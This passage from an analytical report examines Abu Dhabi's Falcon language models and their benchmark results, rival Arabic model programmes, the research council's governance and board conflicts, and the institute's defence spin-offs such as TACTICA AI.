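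Institute staff also helped to build the leaderboard, and Falcon's developers created one of its seven tests, AlGhafa. Falcon-H1 Arabic did especially well on that test, scoring higher than every model listed on the leaderboard. Its other especially strong result was on a human translation of a well-known English exam, which the institute did not create, so the institute's familiarity with AlGhafa cannot explain both results.

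Arabic-DeepSeek-R1 beat Falcon on all seven tests, which raises a harder question about the institute's strategy. Instead of building a model from scratch, Singh and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and trained a small add-on with 372 million tokens of mostly Arabic examples.

The comparison is imperfect. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger, and GPT-5.1 generated the reasoning examples. Singh and colleagues also scored their model by the answer it gave after reasoning, while the leaderboard normally scores models by the probability they assign to each option. Even so, adapting a strong foreign model seems to be a cheaper way to build one that is good at Arabic.

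In October 2026 Al Bannai said that having these capabilities in the UAE gave the country real freedom to keep developing them and to set its own priorities. Owning the model matters less than this suggests, because nobody can withdraw DeepSeek's weights from a ministry that has already downloaded them. The stronger argument is that the institute's staff know how to train their own models, whereas a country that only adapts foreign models depends on others to release the next one.

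The institute also has a strong rival in Abu Dhabi. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) develops the Jais models with the local company Inception and the American chipmaker Cerebras. The Jais Team trained Jais 2 from scratch in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic. The team reported that Jais 2 led the open models it tested on the same leaderboard. The developers of Falcon and Jais have both claimed the lead, each in a comparison with models they chose themselves.

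Falcon is better for long documents because it accepts up to 32 times as much text. The competition is closer in dialects. The university and Inception42 launched Jais 3 in October 2026, and the Jais platform can transcribe dialects from 19 Arab countries, according to Arafa (2026) in *Talking your language*.

### Falcon-Emirati and the Alyah test

The institute developed Falcon-Emirati from Falcon-H1 Arabic, using local Emirati material, standard Arabic texts about Emirati heritage, and artificial examples based on dialect resources. It scored 84.83% on the Alyah test and beat every open Arabic and multilingual model in the comparison, according to a state news agency report published in Al Bayan, *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026).

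The institute made the test itself. TII's *Alyah* (2026) describes 1,173 multiple-choice questions, collected from native Emirati speakers, about greetings, proverbs, poetry, manners and heritage. Shaikha Alsuwaidi and Omar Alkaabi worked on both the test and the model, according to the contributor list in *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026). The model's developers therefore knew what the test would measure, though this does not mean the model trained on the answers.

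In January 2026 the institute published scores for more than 50 models. These are some of the versions trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Score on Alyah |
|---|---|
| Falcon-H1 Arabic 7B | 82.18% |
| ALLaM 7B, from Saudi Arabia | 77.24% |
| Gemma 3 27B, by Google | 74.68% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, by Alibaba | 74.60% |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 71.10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, by Meta | 69.74% |
| Qwen3-14B, by Alibaba | 26.00% |

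Most of Falcon-Emirati's lead came from Falcon-H1 Arabic, the earlier model, which was already ahead of the other models in the table. Falcon-Emirati's extra training raised the score by 2.65 points, or about 31 more correct answers out of 1,173.

In its commentary, the institute calls Jais 2 70B the best of the large models, but the table has no score for it. The October announcement also did not list the models compared, so it is unclear whether Falcon-Emirati beat Jais 2.

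Some of the low scores also look wrong. Qwen3-14B scored 57.29% before instruction training and 26% after it, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The training is unlikely to have erased so much knowledge. A more likely cause is a scoring method that does not suit models that reason before they answer, a problem Singh and colleagues described on the Arabic leaderboard.

Falcon-Emirati's Alyah score cannot show whether the model speaks the dialect well, because Alyah is a multiple-choice test. MBZUAI tested this ability separately in 13 national dialects. According to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI builds first cultural benchmark for Arabic AI*, leading models picked the culturally appropriate reply about 95% of the time but succeeded only about half the time when they had to write in dialect, and Emirati was among the hardest dialects. Falcon-Emirati may do better than those models.

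Falcon ASR transcribes standard Arabic, Emirati, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. It also timestamps each word, which helps with subtitles and searchable recordings. The institute said Falcon ASR beat a model with 30 billion parameters on Emirati speech. If outside tests confirm this, it would show how well a small, specialised model can perform.

### Falcon, the leading open-weight models and K2

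Falcon no longer competes to be the strongest open-weight model, as Falcon 180B did in 2023. The leaders are now Chinese and many times larger than any recent Falcon. When AlQadi and colleagues needed two open models with strong Arabic to check test questions, they chose Alibaba's Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). Using Falcon to check tests for Falcon would have looked biased, but the choice still shows that the institute's own researchers trusted these two models.

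Falcon is more competitive among small models. *Falcon-H1* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2025) reported that the half-billion-parameter version performed about as well as typical 7-billion-parameter models from 2024, and that the 34-billion version matched or beat models with about 70 billion. Those comparisons date from mid-2025, and competitors have since released newer small models, including hybrids such as Qwen3.5. Falcon's clearest strengths today are Arabic, long texts and low memory use.

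Abu Dhabi has a second, more open programme, also at MBZUAI. In September 2026 the university released its K2 models with their training data and code, which makes them fully open. Researchers can search K2's training data for leaked test questions, or change one step of the training and run it again, which they cannot do with Falcon-H1 because it is only open-weight.

Both programmes give Abu Dhabi its own staff who can train language models and let outsiders download those models, but their owners have different aims. The university behind K2 gains when other researchers can check and extend its work. The council also wants to sell products built on Falcon, so it has a reason to keep some details of the training private. K2's openness mainly benefits laboratories with enough computing power to repeat the training, while a small Falcon model is more useful to a developer with a single laptop.

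## Office holders, companies and the council's place in government, 2023 to 2026

The people who run the council also run much of Abu Dhabi's economy. Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, the emirate's crown prince since 2023, has chaired the council's board since it was formed.

| Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman of the council's board | Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed | Since May 2020 |
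| Secretary general | Faisal Al Bannai | Since May 2020 |
| Director general | Shahab Issa Abu Shahab | In office in October 2026 |
| Chief executive of the institute | Ray O. Johnson, then Najwa Aaraj | Aaraj in office by May 2024 and still in June 2026 |
| Chief executive of ASPIRE | Arthur Morrish, later Stephane Timpano | Morrish was the first; Timpano in office in 2024 |
| Chief executive of VentureOne | Reda Nidhakou | In office in 2024 |

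Two of the early chief executives came from the American defence industry. Johnson had been chief technology officer of Lockheed Martin. Morrish joined from Raytheon and had earlier directed the Tactical Technology Office at DARPA, the US military's research agency, according to Mid-East.Info.

The first board consisted of Khaled, Al Bannai and three officials with backgrounds in education, economic development and the environment. After becoming chairman of the Executive Council in 2023, Khaled replaced those three with five new members, whom the Abu Dhabi Media Office named in its notice of the change. Advanced Technology Research Council's *Executive Board* lists their other jobs:

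- Sultan Al Jaber runs the state oil company ADNOC and is the federal minister of industry and advanced technology.
- Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala.
- Mohamed Alsuwaidi runs the state holding company ADQ and is the federal minister of investment.
- Mansoor Al Mansoori is chief operating officer of the AI company G42 and chairs the emirate's health department.
- Ahmed Al Kuttab chairs the Department of Government Enablement, which runs the emirate's digital services.

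The list is undated, so some of these jobs may have changed. The new members control budgets large enough to buy what the institute develops or to invest in it, which suits a council that wants to sell its research. But they are busy, and several oversee organisations that could become the council's customers, partners or competitors.

### What the secretary general and the board decide

Under the founding law, published in the Government of Abu Dhabi's *The Official Gazette* (2020), the secretary general drafts the council's annual budget, strategy and organisational structure. The board approves each draft, and the Executive Council gives final approval. As secretary general, Al Bannai is a full member of the board, so he also helps to decide on his own proposals.

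Al Bannai needs no further approval for daily business. He may hire experts and set their pay, open bank accounts in the council's name and represent it in court. The board may also delegate some of its powers to him. The law does not mention a director general. The Executive Council created or filled that post by a later resolution, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office announced the resolution without describing the post's duties. Al Bannai may delegate powers to senior staff in writing, but it is unclear how much of the daily work he has passed to Abu Shahab.

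Decisions to start companies reach the top of the council, as three ventures founded in 2024 show. In July the board reviewed plans for new ventures under VentureOne, the council's commercial arm (Abu Dhabi Media Office, 2024). Khaled approved them at a later meeting that year (Abu Dhabi Media Office, 2024). They became QuantumGate, which sells encryption meant to withstand quantum computers; SteerAI, which converts vehicles to drive themselves; and Nabat, which uses drones and AI to restore mangroves. It is less clear whether the board ever voted on releasing Falcon's weights.

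Outside checks on the council are limited. It must report to the Executive Council every three months on its budget, finances and progress, and external auditors must verify its accounts. The law does not require anyone to publish the reports or the audits, and the board chooses the auditors. When the council began, Khaled chaired its board and his father chaired the Executive Council. Khaled has chaired both since 2023, so he leads both the body that submits the budget and the body that gives it final approval.

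### AI71 and the first customers for Falcon

The council launched AI71 in November 2023 to sell products built on Falcon. Most Falcon models have open weights, so anyone can download them for free, and AI71 has to earn its money by adapting models to customers' records, building applications and keeping them running.

Part of its offer is self-hosting, in which the customer copies the model's weights to a server it controls and runs the model there. Employees' questions travel to that server over the organisation's internal network. If an answer depends on internal files, a search program finds the relevant passages and adds them to the question before the model processes it. The data stays in-house, but the customer has to install updates and watch for misuse, which a cloud provider would otherwise do.

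The Abu Dhabi government is an obvious buyer. Its TAMM app brings together public services such as permits, bills and health appointments, and a model that answers residents' questions there would handle a lot of personal information. The council is well placed to win the work because Al Kuttab, whose department runs TAMM, sits on its board. That connection could help the institute learn what a customer needs, but it could also make it harder for the department to choose a better product from another supplier.

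TAMM has not relied on Falcon alone, however. Microsoft has said that the platform's AI assistant uses its Azure OpenAI service, which provides OpenAI's closed models. If Abu Dhabi's government chose a foreign model for its best-known AI product, that weakens the claim that Falcon meets the need for a home-grown alternative, at least for this kind of work. Still, a government can sensibly use several models, and Falcon may handle tasks that residents never see. Falcon's sales are much less well documented than its downloads. AI71 does not appear to have published its revenue, its number of paying customers or the share of government requests that Falcon answers.

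ASPIRE uses prizes to encourage research outside the institute. In April 2024 it held the first race of the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League at the Yas Marina Circuit, with a prize fund of $2.25 million. Eight teams received the same type of racing car and wrote their own software to drive it, so the race mainly compared their programming. The team from the Technical University of Munich won. DARPA had used similar contests in the 2000s to speed up work on driverless cars. Such a prize lets a funder pay for results without choosing a team in advance, but the knowledge stays with the winner, in this case a German university, unless Abu Dhabi hires the people or buys the software.

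### The AI council under Tahnoun bin Zayed

In January 2024 Abu Dhabi created a second body with a similar name, the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, or AI council. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, a brother of the president, chairs it. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and chairs G42 and the AI investment company MGX. Khaled is his deputy on the AI council, and Al Bayan still listed him in that role in October 2026.

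| | Research council (ATRC) | AI council (AIATC) |
|---|---|---|
| Created | May 2020 | January 2024 |
| Chairman | Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed | Tahnoun bin Zayed |
| Main task | Propose research policy, fund research, run laboratories and start companies | Develop and carry out policy on AI investment, research and use |
| Al Bannai's role | Secretary general | Member |

The AI council's other founding members were Al Mubarak, Al Mansoori, the senior finance official Jassem Al Zaabi and Peng Xiao, chief executive of G42. Four of the research council's seven board members joined the AI council: Khaled, Al Mubarak, Al Mansoori and Al Bannai.

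On paper, the two councils' mandates overlap. The 2020 law lets the research council set research priorities in fields including AI. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, Tahnoun told a meeting in June 2025 that the AI council's job covers policy for AI investments, research and applications, including research programmes and their funding. The members also heard an update on the research council's work.

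This suggests that the AI council leads on AI strategy and large investments, while the research council still runs its own laboratories. But an update does not show that permission was required, and the institute had already released its first three Falcon models when the AI council began work. Nothing public shows that the AI council has approved or blocked a Falcon release. Members who sit on both councils probably settle most disagreements before either council has to vote.

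The arrangement also puts two rival model programmes under many of the same people. Inception, which helps to develop the Jais models, belongs to G42, so a G42 executive has sat on the board that oversees Falcon. Competition may push both programmes to improve, and having two gives a small state a fallback if one fails, but it means paying twice for Arabic data, computing and scarce staff. Al Mansoori brings expertise in the field to the board but works for a company with an interest in what the institute does next.

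### Al Bannai's federal roles

Al Bannai's influence now extends beyond the emirate. In April 2024 Mohamed bin Zayed, as president, appointed him adviser for strategic research and advanced technology affairs, with the rank of minister (The National, *UAE President issues federal decree to appoint advanced technology adviser*, 2024). The rank is equal to that of federal cabinet members but does not by itself give him a ministry. At the time, he was also secretary general of the council and chairman of EDGE, the state defence group.

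In August 2026 the president created a federal programme for science and advanced technology. According to Al Bayan, a supreme committee under Mansour bin Zayed, another of the president's brothers, supervises the programme. Al Bannai's seat on the committee gives him a formal role in national science policy, whereas the research council's legal powers apply only within Abu Dhabi.

Some later reports list only some of his posts. Al Bayan called him both presidential adviser and secretary general in September 2026 and again on 12 October, but mentioned only the advisory post in its report of a talk he gave on 10 November. Newspapers often shorten a speaker's titles, and no successor appears to have been announced, so he was most likely still secretary general in December 2026.

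His position at EDGE is less certain. Business Today Middle East's *H.E. Faisal Al Bannai, Chairman, EDGE Group* (2026) still listed him as chairman in June, but the reports from September to November left out the title. His posts at EDGE and the council had overlapped since 2020.

### Civilian research and defence

The institute's defence work became much more visible in 2026 through three start-ups that use its technology. TACTICA AI helps commanders and emergency services decide what to do. SIRBAI coordinates groups of autonomous machines, including swarms. CENTAURE.AI connects existing cameras and sensors to detect threats and manage the response.

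TACTICA AI is the best documented of the three. Its software combines satellite images, video, sensor readings and public information into a single picture. The user sets a goal, and AI agents choose the data and tools to pursue it, according to Middle East AI News' *TII spinout TACTICA AI brings Agentic AI to mission-critical ops* (2026). For example, a coastguard officer could ask for ships behaving unusually near a port. The system might find vessels in a satellite image, compare their movements with earlier records and suggest where to send a patrol. It can run on a mobile set of computers, so it can be self-hosted even in places without a dependable connection.

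The start-up grew out of a group of about 15 people connected to the institute. They had the idea in the summer of 2025 and showed a working version at the Dubai Airshow late that year. Opexnews reported that they installed the system with its user in the first hours of Epic Fury, the US operation against Iran that began in 2026, and had it fully operational in less than 45 days. Middle East AI News gave the development time as under 35 days, which is hard to reconcile with the longer history unless it refers to one version. Neither outlet identified the user or reported how often the system's advice was right, so outsiders cannot judge how well it worked. It is unclear whether Falcon is one of the system's components.

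All three start-ups appeared at Eurosatory, a defence exhibition in Paris, in June 2026. The Technology Innovation Institute's *From Deep Science to Defence Deployment* (2026) said that their debut supported EDGE's expansion in Europe, where the group had opened a Paris office, and that the companies would "support EDGE's wider defence and security ecosystem". The council's research was helping EDGE's business, and according to that month's trade press, EDGE's chairman was also the council's secretary general.

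The institute stressed that people make the decisions, but the products it described allow machines more autonomy than that suggests. CENTAURE.AI can recommend a response to a threat or carry one out. SIRBAI's chief technology officer, Dario Albani, said operators would "supervise the mission rather than micromanage it". An operator who supervises many machines at once, instead of approving each action, may notice a mistake only after it happens, especially when the machines act faster than a person can follow. The institute did not explain which actions need approval, and it published no test results with the announcement.

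On 12 October 2026 Hamdan bin Mohammed, crown prince of Dubai and the UAE's defence minister, attended a meeting of the research council in Abu Dhabi. The fullest public account is in Al Bayan, a newspaper of Dubai's state media company. Hamdan watched a presentation on TACTICA AI's uses in defence, security, crisis management and city operations. Al Bannai and Abu Shahab were there, along with the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, and the head of the defence minister's office, Major General Khalifa Al Hamli. Chaouki Kasmi attended as both co-founder of TACTICA AI and chief innovation officer of the institute. Al Bannai is the only board member named in the account, so the event was probably a briefing for an important customer rather than a decision-making meeting.

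Four weeks later Al Bannai spoke about military technology in a session on strategic national industries at the UAE government's annual meetings. Using drone subsystems as his example, he argued that Emirati engineers who understand the parts can adapt them to different missions and keep improving them throughout their service life. He also described an AI system that extracts information from satellite images. Al Bayan did not name the system, so it is unclear whether it was TACTICA AI. Engineers had installed equipment alongside the armed forces, watched it in the field and used the soldiers' comments to improve it. Al Bannai said that systems developed at home would make the country less dependent on imports.

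This is a good argument for close contact between researchers and soldiers. A laboratory that never meets its users can spend years on the wrong problem. The same image-analysis software can find a flood or a military vehicle, so separate civilian and military laboratories would be wasteful for a country with few specialists. One person in charge of both can also move staff and money quickly, which may have helped TACTICA AI reach its user within hours.

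It is a weaker argument for giving both posts to the same person, because the armed forces could work directly with the institute even if EDGE had a different chairman. Someone who holds both posts helps choose a public body's research priorities and drafts its budget while leading a company that stands to gain from them. A rival arms company or a university could reasonably doubt that its proposal would get an equal hearing. The founding law has no conflict-of-interest rule of its own, though it places the council's staff under Abu Dhabi's general employment laws, which may contain one. Neither the council nor EDGE appears to have published a policy on when Al Bannai must step aside.

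State ownership of EDGE reduces one danger, because profits from a favourable decision go to the state and not to the company's chairman as an owner. But the state can still pay too much, back the wrong technology or neglect civilian research if the same small group proposes, approves and buys a product. Khaled's board is the natural place to catch such mistakes, and its members have the experience to do it, but they meet in private and most also answer to the same leadership.

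Defence work also makes misuse harder to detect from outside, because governments have good reasons to keep military systems secret. The sworn account of DarkMatter's hacking unit came from an American prosecution, not from any inquiry in the UAE. That history gives foreign partners, such as the French company Safran, which works with TACTICA AI, a reason to ask who uses the software, for what purpose, and who can order it switched off, though it does not show that the institute's products are misused.
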